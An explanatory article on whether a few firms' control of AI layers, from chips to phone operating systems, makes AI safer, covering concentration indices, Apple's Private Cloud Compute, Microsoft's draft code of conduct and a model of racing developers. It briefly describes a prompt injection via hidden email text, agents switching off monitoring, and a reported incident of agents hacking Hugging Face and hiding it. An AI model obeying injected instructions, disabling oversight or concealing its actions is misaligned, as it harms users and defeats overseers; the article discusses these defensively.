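# Whether control of AI platforms by a few firms makes AI safer or more dangerous

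## Who controls the layers of AI, from chips to phones

An AI platform is a product or service through which the public, or other companies' software, uses artificial intelligence. Examples include ChatGPT, phone operating systems, cloud services that rent out computing power, and models that developers pay to use in their own apps. A few firms own most of the important platforms. Some people argue that this makes AI safer, because a firm that owns the whole product can apply the same safeguards to everyone who uses it. Others argue that it traps customers, shuts out rivals and could, at the extreme, give a few owners political power that nobody can check. Both arguments assume that a few firms are in control. Whether they are depends a good deal on which part of the industry one looks at and what one counts.

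### One request, five layers

Suppose someone with an Android phone asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to move a dentist's appointment to Thursday. The assistant's app picks up the speech. The app runs on the operating system, Android, whose permissions determine whether it may listen for a spoken wake phrase, read the screen or change the calendar. The app passes the request to a model, the trained neural network that turns the words into an answer or an instruction for the calendar. Phones can run small models, but larger ones run in data centres, which form the cloud layer. The data centres do the arithmetic on accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. The result goes back to the app, and Android's permissions apply again before the app can move the appointment.

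Google makes that app, that operating system and that model. It also runs the cloud and designs accelerators for it. Economists call this vertical integration, meaning that one firm owns several successive layers of a supply chain.

When a user sends the same request from the Claude app on an iPhone, the screen looks much the same, but four companies have some say over whether it works. Anthropic makes the app and the model. Apple makes the phone and its operating system, iOS, so it sets the limits on what Claude can do there. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which have both invested in Anthropic and sell assistants that compete with Claude.

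The main firms occupy the layers roughly as follows.

| Firm | Accelerators and other chips | Data centres | Models | Operating system | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs its own | Sells cloud services | Gemini; stake in Anthropic | Android | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Designs some | Sells cloud services | MAI; stake in OpenAI | Windows | Copilot |
| Amazon | Designs its own | Sells cloud services | Nova; stake in Anthropic | Fire and Echo devices | Alexa |
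| Meta | Designs some | Mainly for its own use | Its own | Headsets only | Meta AI |
| Apple | Designs its own, mostly for devices | Mainly for its own use | Its own, built partly on Google's | iOS | Siri |
| OpenAI | Mainly other firms' | Rents most | GPT | None | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Mainly other firms' | Rents most | Claude | None | Claude |

None of the seven manufactures advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators the industry buys, the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

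A table of owners leaves out the deals between them. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to record those deals systematically in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They collected more than 13,000 public documents about 36 model developers, dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract every investment, supply contract, partnership and similar tie. Google had the most ties, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and OpenAI appeared together in all 48 months, each time with an investment tie, and Google and Anthropic appeared together in 44.

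Some of the chains are circular. Microsoft invested in G42, an Emirati AI company that helped found the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In other cases, one company has bought another outright. Elon Musk's AI company xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX therefore now owns a social network, the model that powers features on it, and the computing and satellite connections underneath.

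Public documents are an imperfect record of who controls these layers. For example, Cen and colleagues found that reports from the same week of February 2026 put Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI at either roughly $20 billion or up to $100 billion.

### Concentration within a layer and control across layers

Concentration within a layer means that a few firms hold most of one market, such as cloud services. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in the market:

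HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds the squares of firms' market shares, so three firms with 50, 30 and 20 percent give a score of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with 50 percent adds 25 times as much as a firm with 10 percent. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 2.6 in this example. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

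A firm has control across layers when it holds a strong position in several markets that depend on each other, whether through ownership, investment or contract. The index for any single market doesn't measure this. If five layers each had six equal firms, every layer would score about 1,667, below the American threshold, whether the firms were thirty separate companies or the same six in every layer. But if they were the same six, anyone who wanted to start a business in one layer would have to buy from, or sell through, companies that compete with it. Those companies might deny the new business what it needs or overcharge for it, which economists call foreclosure.

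Partial ties between firms cause a similar problem even within one layer, because whoever calculates the index has to decide whether two linked firms count as one. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI's own products had 39 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 and Microsoft's had 30 percent. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. They contribute 2,421 points to the index if counted as two firms, but 4,761 if counted as one supplier with 69 percent. The market has changed a great deal since, but anyone calculating the index still has to choose whether to treat Anthropic as wholly independent of Amazon and Google or to group them together.

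### What the current figures leave out

The broadest set of measurements comes from the economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for each step from minerals to models and found that it rises steeply towards the raw materials.

Measured concentration is low among developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The index was about 490 in 2025, which is what roughly twenty developers with equal shares would produce. But it is based on the number of models each organisation released, so a model used by a billion people counts the same as one that hardly anyone uses.

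Akimitsu also gives an index weighted by use, which stood at 1,149 on 20 July 2026, with the largest provider at 19 percent. This is a better measure, but the data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to whichever model they pick. Its users are presumably the ones most willing to switch. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 percent of the activity there. Their share is probably not that high among people who use an assistant on their phone.

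For those people the market is much more concentrated. Fortune (2026) reported estimates from the data firm Apptopia that gave ChatGPT 45.3 percent of the market for chatbot apps, down from 69.1 percent in January 2025, and Gemini 25.2 percent, up from 14.7. The squares of those two current shares add up to about 2,690, before counting any other assistant. The same sum for January 2025 is about 4,990, so concentration has fallen fast but is still well over the American threshold. The shares are also less certain than the decimals suggest, since Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, dated the loss of ChatGPT's majority to June, months after Apptopia's estimate had put it under half.

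In November 2026, OpenAI's Adam Fry said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion users to 1.2 billion in two months, according to *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, a gain of 350 million in a year. The comparison slightly overstates Gemini's relative reach, because ChatGPT had already reached a billion weekly users, a stricter measure, by the summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* estimated that about one in eight people online used ChatGPT in a given week at that point. All these figures are based on the companies' own counts. Someone who uses both apps is counted in both totals, and Google's total counts a person who asks one question a month the same as one who runs a business on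 Gemini.

In cloud services, Akimitsu puts the combined share of the three largest firms, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, at 63 percent in 2025 and the index at 1,410. These are shares of revenue, used as a proxy for shares of computing capacity, which are harder to find. Revenue from outside customers also excludes the computing that a company keeps for its own models, which is a large amount for Google. The shares may also be out of date, because Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.71 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

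Concentration is much higher in chips. One firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, which alone would put the index above 7,000. The fast memory that sits beside an accelerator scores 4,174, the advanced packaging that joins the two scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because only ASML makes them. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate has focused on the least concentrated layer.

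That is right about models as developers buy them, but the comparison runs from cloud to models and omits the phone's operating system. Outside China, nearly every phone runs Android or iOS, and a market split between two firms scores at least 5,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index. So the layer closest to the user, where permissions determine what an assistant can do, is also one of the concentrated ones.

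Grouping the same models by country instead of by firm changes the answer again. Akimitsu's index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure is provisional and rests on only 23 models released by July. The 2025 figure, around 4,000, is firmer because it covers 164 frontier models, of which Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. An index by country treats each country's developers as a single actor, so it is useful for judging what the American or Chinese government could command or cut off, but of very little use for judging whether OpenAI faces serious competition from Google.

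Cen and colleagues come closest to measuring control across layers. The most connected tenth of firms in their data held about 80 percent of established ties between companies, and the share rose to about 85 percent for computing hardware. Their method is biased toward finding ties to model developers because the search starts from 36 of them. It also counts a small partnership and a multibillion-dollar contract as one tie each. They expect that weighting firms by revenue would show more concentration, which seems likely.

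Critics put it more strongly. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power*, a summary of research by fellows the fund supports, holds that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control the cloud, dominate the distribution of models and shape start-ups through their investments. "Control" is a strong word for the cloud market alone, where the three are rivals with a combined share of 63 percent. The claim is more persuasive when cloud, distribution and investment are considered together, because the same company may be a start-up's cloud provider, shareholder and competitor.

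Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that the change becomes unprofitable. No index is enough to determine how much of it a firm has. A firm may hold a large market share because its product is better, and it may lose that share quickly if the product gets worse.

### Why costs favour a few large firms

Korinek and Vipra attribute the tendency towards concentration to the cost structure of AI models. Training a model is a very large fixed cost, paid before the first customer arrives. Adapting the model to a particular use costs much less, and answering each request costs less still. This creates economies of scale, because the average cost per customer falls as the fixed cost is spread over more customers. If a model cost $1 billion to train, a developer with 10 million customers would need to recover $100 from each to cover training,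 while one with a billion customers would need to recover $1. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can check computer code, edit a letter and plan a holiday, so one payment for training serves many markets.

The fixed cost has also been climbing. Korinek and Vipra cite one estimate that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and another that such spending had grown about threefold a year. Besides raising the money, a newcomer has to get scarce accelerators, most of which come from one supplier.

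Owners of search engines, email services and social networks hold data that outsiders cannot collect. Data on the open web is also becoming harder to collect. By one count that Korinek and Vipra report, 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software. A popular assistant also produces a record of what people ask and where the answers fail, which its owner can use to improve the next version and attract more people. Artificial training data weakens this advantage somewhat by letting developers use computing power to generate text they lack, though it is most useful to developers that have the computing power.

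None of this makes a monopoly inevitable. When Korinek and Vipra first described the market in September 2023, OpenAI had a clear technical lead, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. Fixed costs may also matter less now, because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, can use far more computing power per request than chatbots do. That raises v, which does not fall as the number of customers grows. The greater demand for computing power also makes chips and data centres more valuable, which shifts the advantage towards the firms that own them.

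### Unsafe AI and too much power

People who worry about who owns AI often have two different dangers in mind. The first is that AI is unsafe. This includes accidents, such as an agent deleting a company's records; misuse, such as a criminal getting a model to write an attack on a bank; and loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The second is that the owners of AI gain too much power over everyone else, including customers, rivals and governments.

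One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the harm would disappear if the system did exactly what its owner wanted and nothing else. An accident would disappear, and so would the attack on the bank, unless the owner wanted it. Excessive power would remain, and it gets worse as the system becomes more obedient.

A measure that reduces one danger can therefore increase the other. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with the hardware can run and alter it without permission, which weakens the developer's control. The developer can also no longer withdraw the model or stop someone from removing its safeguards. Korinek and Vipra credit open release with large economic benefits but warn that it may carry safety risks once models are capable enough. A rule that let only three or four approved firms train the most capable models would give inspectors fewer places to watch, but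 it would also give those firms something no one else was allowed to build. If AI came to perform any intellectual task a person can, a scenario Korinek and Vipra call speculative, they expect that concentration in this market would give its owners power well beyond the economy.

Reducing one danger does not always increase the other. Outside inspectors with real access to a company's models could look for defects and for abuse by the company in the same visit, and an owner who answers to nobody can be careless as well as domineering. But the two dangers arise at different layers. Having twenty developers of frontier models is a safety concern because any one of their twenty sets of safeguards might fail. An iPhone owner may be able to choose among all twenty developers' assistants and still depend on Apple for what the chosen assistant can do.

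## The case that integrated platform owners deploy AI widely and safely

Apple, Google and Microsoft say this kind of dependence benefits users. Apple (2026) announced an architecture that integrates its AI models "deep into Apple's platforms" and is "uniquely designed to protect users' privacy". Google promised in a 2025 technical brief on Private AI Compute, its protected cloud service for AI, that "user data is not available to anyone other than the user". Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, wrote in November 2025 that it wanted AI that is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits".

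These companies are promoting their own products, but they have a serious argument. A firm that owns the phone, the software and the servers can put a safeguard wherever it works best and then give it to all its users, while a company that makes only a chatbot has to rely on other firms for safeguards outside the chatbot.

### What control of several layers makes possible

The simplest advantage is distribution. Apple (2026) said that Siri AI, the rebuilt version of its assistant, would run on phones as old as the iPhone 15 Pro. Owners of those phones get the assistant and its privacy protections through a software update, without having to look for either. Stratechery's *Apple's 50 Years of Integration* argues the commercial side of this point, that people will still need a device to reach AI however powerful it becomes.

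Companies can reach many people without owning the device, though. ChatGPT passed a billion users even though OpenAI had no phone operating system. Apple's reach also has limits. Siri AI started in English, it doesn't run on older iPhones, and Apple's most advanced on-device model needs an iPhone Air or 17 Pro. Apple left out China while it dealt with regulators there, and it delayed Siri AI on iPhones in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act.

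Permissions are a better argument for control by the platform owner. Suppose an email contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. The model may follow the instruction. But if the operating system requires the user to confirm before any message leaves the phone, the attack fails whether or not the model recognizes it. Only the owner of the operating system can enforce such a rule on every app. This supports having one firm control the permissions, but it doesn't necessarily support having the same firm make the assistant, since Apple could apply the same rule to Siri and to Claude.

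An owner can also release a feature in stages. Apple gave Siri AI to developers in June 2026, and its newsroom page lists 14 September as the public release date. Starting with a small group limits how many people a fault can harm before someone notices it. This works less well for rare faults. If a fault affects one request in a million, a thousand testers who each make a hundred requests have only about a one in ten chance of seeing it. A hundred million users who each make one request a day would encounter it about a hundred times a day.

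Once someone finds a fault, the owner can replace the model on its servers or withdraw the feature for everyone at once. Any company that hosts its own model can do this, but one that also owns the operating system can change the phone's permissions in the same update. That matters if the fault lies in how the model and the phone work together.

Finally, users know which company is responsible when an integrated product fails. If Claude on an iPhone fails to move an appointment, Anthropic, Apple and the cloud provider can each blame another company. If Siri fails, Apple is responsible because it puts its name on the whole product, even though it doesn't own every layer beneath Siri. Apple built its newest models with technology from Google's Gemini and runs the most demanding requests in Google's data centres. A company that owned fewer layers could accept the same responsibility by contract.

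Size helps with all of this because safety work, like training, is largely a fixed cost. Red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses, costs about the same whether a model has a million users or a billion. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an alliance with 18 universities for this kind of testing.

### How Private Cloud Compute works

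Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for the phone, is the most detailed example of a safeguard built across several layers. An encrypted messaging service can deliver a message without reading it, but an AI server needs the readable text of a request to, for example, summarise it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a way to let the server read a request while preventing anyone at Apple from reading it.

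Suppose an iPhone user asks for a summary of a long email.

1. The phone's software determines where to run the request. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, tested a 2025 version and found that proofreading, rewriting and image generation stayed on the device. Summaries and suggested email replies went to the servers.
2. The phone needs to prove that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is. It collects single-use tokens that carry a blind signature, which means that Apple signs each token without seeing its serial number. Apple can later recognise its own signature but can't tell which phone received the token.
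3. The phone receives a short list of available servers. Each server supplies an attestation, a signed statement containing a cryptographic fingerprint of all the software it is running.
4. The phone compares the fingerprint with a public log, to which Apple can add entries but from which it can't remove any without detection. If the fingerprint isn't there, the phone sends nothing. If it is, the phone encrypts the email and the instruction so that only the servers it has checked can decrypt them.
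5. The encrypted request goes through a relay that another company operates. The relay handles the phone's internet address but can't read the request, and Apple's server reads the request but doesn't receive the address.
6. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. It has no remote login for Apple's staff and no general-purpose logging, and each restart destroys the key to anything left in its storage.

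The relay and the short list are meant to protect individuals. An attacker who broke into one server would get a small, random portion of the traffic, and would have to compromise other parts of the system to steer a particular person's requests to that server.

Step 4 depends most on ownership. Apple controls the iPhone's operating system, so it can make every iPhone refuse to send data to unlisted software. Apple points out that a browser or phone ordinarily has no widely available way to confirm what software a cloud service is running.

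But the system no longer depends on Apple owning the servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company extended it in June 2026 to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple kept control of the software and added a public ledger of the hardware. For any component that could leak user data, the attestation must use hardware from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor isn't enough to defeat it. Google Cloud says the two companies also made the host software open source so that outsiders could inspect it.

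That weakens the case for owning every layer. If the extended system works as described, Apple needs control of the phone's check and the server software, plus suppliers willing to meet its requirements. It's too early to say whether the two versions are equally secure. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, and InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple was still running its own servers in parallel and hadn't yet updated its security guide.

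### What outsiders can check

Apple publishes each version of the server software as compiled programs within 90 days of adding it to the log, and also publishes some of the source code. Researchers can run the programs on a Mac and claim rewards for finding flaws. Ernst & Young has also reported on Apple's controls over how it sets up the servers, in an assurance report covering the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026).

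Dittmar and colleagues tested the system from the phone's side. They reverse-engineered Apple's software, confirmed that it used the published protocol, and wrote a program to send their own questions. The answers didn't depend on earlier questions, as one would expect if the servers kept nothing. This isn't proof, since a server could store a question and never use it in an answer.

The researchers also found that Apple's running system differed from its documentation and published code. The servers accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times. They also accepted tokens from a different Mac, although Apple's documentation describes a check that should have stopped this, and they skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code. None of these faults gave the researchers access to other people's requests, but they show that reading the published code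 isn't enough to know what the servers are doing.

Users still have to take some things on trust. Attestation shows that a server is running a particular program, but *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation can't show that the program has no flaws or backdoors. Someone has to find those by inspection, which is slow when most of the software is available only in compiled form. Researchers also can't rebuild the programs from source to check that they match the compiled versions. Users have to trust that the hardware is sound and that Apple and the relay company don't combine what they know. In the version Dittmar and colleagues examined, the phone didn't notify users when a request went to the cloud and had no setting to keep everything on the device.

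All of these checks concern privacy, and a private answer can still be wrong or dangerous. The privacy protections may also make other safety work harder. If Apple can't read requests, it can't check them for signs that someone is using the model to plan a crime, or that the model keeps giving bad medical advice. Apple's protocol allows for blocking abusive devices, but Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple wasn't yet using that feature. An owner that stores conversations could investigate such problems much more easily, but its users would give up the privacy that Apple offers.

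### One set of rules for Microsoft's models

Microsoft offers an example of central control over how models behave. In September 2026, Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which is meant to apply to all the models it builds itself. Microsoft wants the draft to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

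BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) gives the code's main rules: a model must never resist correction or shutdown, it must communicate in ways people can understand, and any violation counts as a failure. An agent that completes a task by switching off its monitoring software has therefore failed. This last rule is aimed at agents that go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the discussion about AI safety had become urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July and at times tried to hide what they had done.

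The draft is evidence of what Microsoft intends. When it came out, Microsoft had not yet used it in training. Suleyman said that would happen after six weeks of public consultation, so the draft can't explain how any Microsoft model behaved before then.

The code also doesn't cover everything Microsoft sells. *Microsoft MAI Models Explained* (Laurent, 2026) notes that Microsoft's Copilot assistants also run models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies train their models under their own rules, so two people using Copilot could be talking to models with different instructions about the same situation. Microsoft can add filters and permissions around another company's model, but it can't retrain that model to follow the code.

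Where the code does apply, it imposes consistency on disputed questions as well as obvious safeguards. In the draft, Microsoft declares its AI "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare. Anthropic, in its equivalent document, says it is "deeply uncertain" whether its model Claude could develop sentience or moral status. If one company supplied everyone's assistant, people would hear only that company's answer to this question from their assistants.

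### Why one monopolist can be better than two

There is also an economic reason to think integrated owners will spread AI more widely. If one firm has a monopoly on the model and another on the assistant, each adds its own profit margin, and the user pays both. Economists call this double marginalisation.

Suppose a model developer charges an assistant maker w for each unit sold, and neither firm has any other costs. Demand for the assistant is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. The assistant maker earns (100 − Q − w)Q, which is highest when Q = (100 − w)/2. The developer knows this, so it sets w = 50, which maximises its own earnings of w(100 − w)/2. The assistant maker then sells 25 units at a price of 75 each.

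If the two firms merge, the charge between them disappears. The merged firm maximises (100 − Q)Q and sells 50 units at 50.

| | Two separate monopolists | One integrated monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 75 | 50 |
| Units sold | 25 | 50 |
| Total profit | 1,875 | 2,500 |
| Consumer surplus | 312.5 | 1,250 |

The merger raises both total profit and consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. So it is good for the firms and for their customers.

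This holds only if both layers start as monopolies. If many assistant makers competed, they would sell at cost, which is the 50 they pay the developer, and users would buy 50 units without any merger. If developers competed as well, the price would fall to zero and users would take 100 units. The separate firms could also solve the problem with a contract in which the developer charges a fixed fee of 1,500 and nothing per unit. The assistant maker would then sell 50 units and keep 1,000, up from 625, and the developer would get 1,500, up from 1,250.

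The example shows that an integrated monopolist can be better than two separate monopolists, which is a fairly weak argument for integration. It also relies on more use being a gain, which is true only if the product is safe enough to use.

### Adapting a model and switching to another

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate economic model, which includes a cost that the textbook example leaves out. In it, a developer supplies an AI model to a separate company, the deployer, which adapts it for an application. A rival developer enters in the second of two periods. Adapting the AI model includes writing instructions for it, connecting it to data and testing the result. The more of this work the deployer does, the better the application and the more people use it.

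In the first period, the deployer's best level of adaptation is

Q₁ = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c

where θ is the revenue from each unit of use, w is the developer's fee, c is the cost of adaptation and η is openness, meaning how much the developer has published to make adaptation easier. A lower fee or a more open model leads to more adaptation.

Using the model also teaches the deployer to adapt it more cheaply next time. A parameter k measures how strong this learning is, and in the basic version none of it carries over to the rival's model. But the developer's published material makes both models cheaper to adapt. In the second period, the deployer chooses the more profitable model.

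If the developer and deployer merge, the fee disappears and the merged firm makes its AI model fully open, since it no longer has a deployer to lose. Both changes encourage adaptation. But in the main version of the economic model, the merged firm has to keep using its own AI model, even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. With those values and k = 0.15, their formulas give the following results, in arbitrary units.

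| | Separate firms | Integrated firm |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation in period 1 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Adaptation in period 2 | 14.1, on the rival's model | 12.1, on its own model |
| Joint profit of developer and deployer | 43.4 | 45.9 |
| Consumer surplus | 103.8 | 92.8 |

The merger doubles adaptation at first, but users later miss out on the better application they would have had if the deployer had stayed separate and switched. The firms benefit overall, while their users end up worse off.

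The result changes when learning is stronger. In this example, the firms gain from merging once k is above about 0.12, but users gain only above about 0.17. Between those values, the firms would want a merger that hurts their users, so a company's enthusiasm for integration isn't good evidence that customers will benefit.

The model assumes that the two developers' AI models are about equally capable. If the rival's were much better, being unable to switch would presumably do more harm. The basic version also rules out buying from a rival, which real integrated firms can do. Microsoft does this in Copilot, and Apple did it when it turned to Google. Xu and colleagues find that letting a merged firm use the rival's AI model for some of its work raises welfare compared with a complete ban. They suggest measuring k by giving teams different amounts of experience with one AI model and comparing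 their costs on new tasks, but they don't estimate it for any real product.

### Whether owners have reason to use the control well

Even if an integrated owner can build better safeguards than anyone else, its incentive to use them depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for. Suppose a safeguard would cost the owner $100 million a year in lost use and prevent $300 million a year of harm to users. The safeguard is worth having, but if the owner expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, adopting it would save the owner $60 million and leave it $40 million worse off. If the owner had the same control of the platform but expected to pay for half the harm, it would save $150 million and adopt the safeguard.

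Platform owners reply that harm from their AI already damages their reputation and exposes them to legal action. LatestLY reported that Suleyman attributes Microsoft's caution partly to its customers, who include around 90 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 share index. A firm that has sold software to big businesses for fifty years has a lot to lose from a reckless product, especially when those customers can sue. Gizmodo accused Microsoft of exploiting businesses' legal fears to sell its own AI model. That accusation supports the owners' reply, because it suggests that some customers will pay for lower legal risk.

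The argument from reputation is persuasive for harms that a customer can see and trace to the supplier. If an agent deletes a company's records, the company will notice and will probably know whose agent it was. The argument is much less persuasive for a quiet leak of private data, or for advice that is slightly wrong for millions of people, none of whom can prove the harm to them. Apple's decision to let outsiders inspect its servers is valuable because it makes a broken promise easier to discover. Reputation can also give a company a motive to hide a failure. Even if integrated firms have reason to be safer, that doesn't establish that they have had better safety records in practice.

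Even a well-meaning owner will make mistakes, and central control spreads them. Apple's devices accept only server software that Apple has approved. This blocks versions altered by outsiders, but if Apple approves a version with a serious flaw, every device will accept it. Apple can distribute a fix just as widely if someone notices the flaw, but until then a cautious user can't choose an older version of the server software. In the version Dittmar and colleagues tested, users could be sure of keeping requests off the servers only if they stopped using Apple's AI features, or at least those known to need the cloud.

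## Keeping the most capable AI in few hands, or spreading it

Developers and governments have to decide who may build the most capable AI models and who may use them. Some people want only a few well-guarded companies to build and use them, at least until the models are safe enough for everyone. Others think this would give those companies too much power and make the models less safe.

### The case for few developers

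One argument for having few developers is that it lowers the chance of a model being stolen. A frontier model is a set of files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance per year of losing its best model to a spy or a dishonest employee. With three developers, the chance that at least one model leaks in a year is about 6 percent. With twenty, it is about 33 percent, and each developer would have to cut its risk to about 0.3 percent to bring the total back to 6 percent. These figures are only an illustration, and thieves would presumably try harder to steal from each developer if there were only three.

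A small group can also agree on limits more easily. If three companies promise not to build something dangerous, only three pairs of companies have to trust each other, compared with 190 pairs if there are twenty companies. Any one company can break the agreement.

The argument with the most theory behind it is about racing between companies. A company that expects a rival to release first has a reason to cut its testing short, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to do the same.

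### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this argument. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so caution always slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

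A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team scores 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

μ determines how much a team can gain by being reckless. If μ is 10, a weaker team usually can't close the gap in capability by dropping its precautions, but if μ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being slightly more reckless than the others.

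Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose they all choose the same s, and then one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The two are equal when

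s = μ / (en)

If μ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety.

When e and μ are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent.

More information about capabilities usually increases the danger. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2. If it chose 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3, and would do so because a nearly 30 percent chance of a safe win is better than the zero it gets from losing.

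The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally mean more danger, but extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

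The model is a weaker argument for concentration than it first appears. In the formula for teams that know nothing, enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) appear only as a product. Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1, so building trust between developers works as well as reducing their number. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, but also sharing discoveries and making agreements.

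The result also depends heavily on the assumption that safety slows teams down. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams need some safety to be effective. This is plausible for products like AI agents, since few businesses will pay for an agent that deletes their files. If precautions raised a team's score, every team would choose complete safety and the number of teams wouldn't matter.

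The model also has only one prize. In the actual market, a company that releases its AI system two months late can still sell it, so it has less reason to take risks to be first. That could change if developers came to believe the first company to reach some level of capability would stay ahead for good.

Finally, we can learn very little about monopoly from the model. In the model, a single team would choose complete safety because it has nobody to beat, caution has no other drawback, and it bears the full harm of any disaster. A real monopolist that doesn't bear all the harm it causes could still have reason to skimp on safety. The model also counts a working AI as a full success for the winner, whatever the winner does with it. The public isn't a player, so the model includes the danger of an owner gaining too much power only through how much the other teams dislike losing.

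### Safety agreements and antitrust law

Instead of merging, the leading developers could agree to slow down, but antitrust law makes this difficult. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. Cartels usually agree to hold back a product, so an agreement to slow down may be illegal even if the companies have good intentions.

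In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. It held that courts applying the Sherman Act can't accept the argument that competition is itself dangerous, and that anyone who wants an exemption should ask Congress.

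Some safety agreements between AI developers carry more legal risk than others. In 2014, the American antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Warning other developers about a new way to defeat safeguards is similar. Developers could probably also design a common safety test, as long as each company decided for itself what to do about the results. An agreement not to release any model before next summer is much riskier, although it would do more to slow a race.

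Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between AI developers. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI developers could similarly agree not to compete on making their systems safer than the law requires, and present the agreement as a safety standard.

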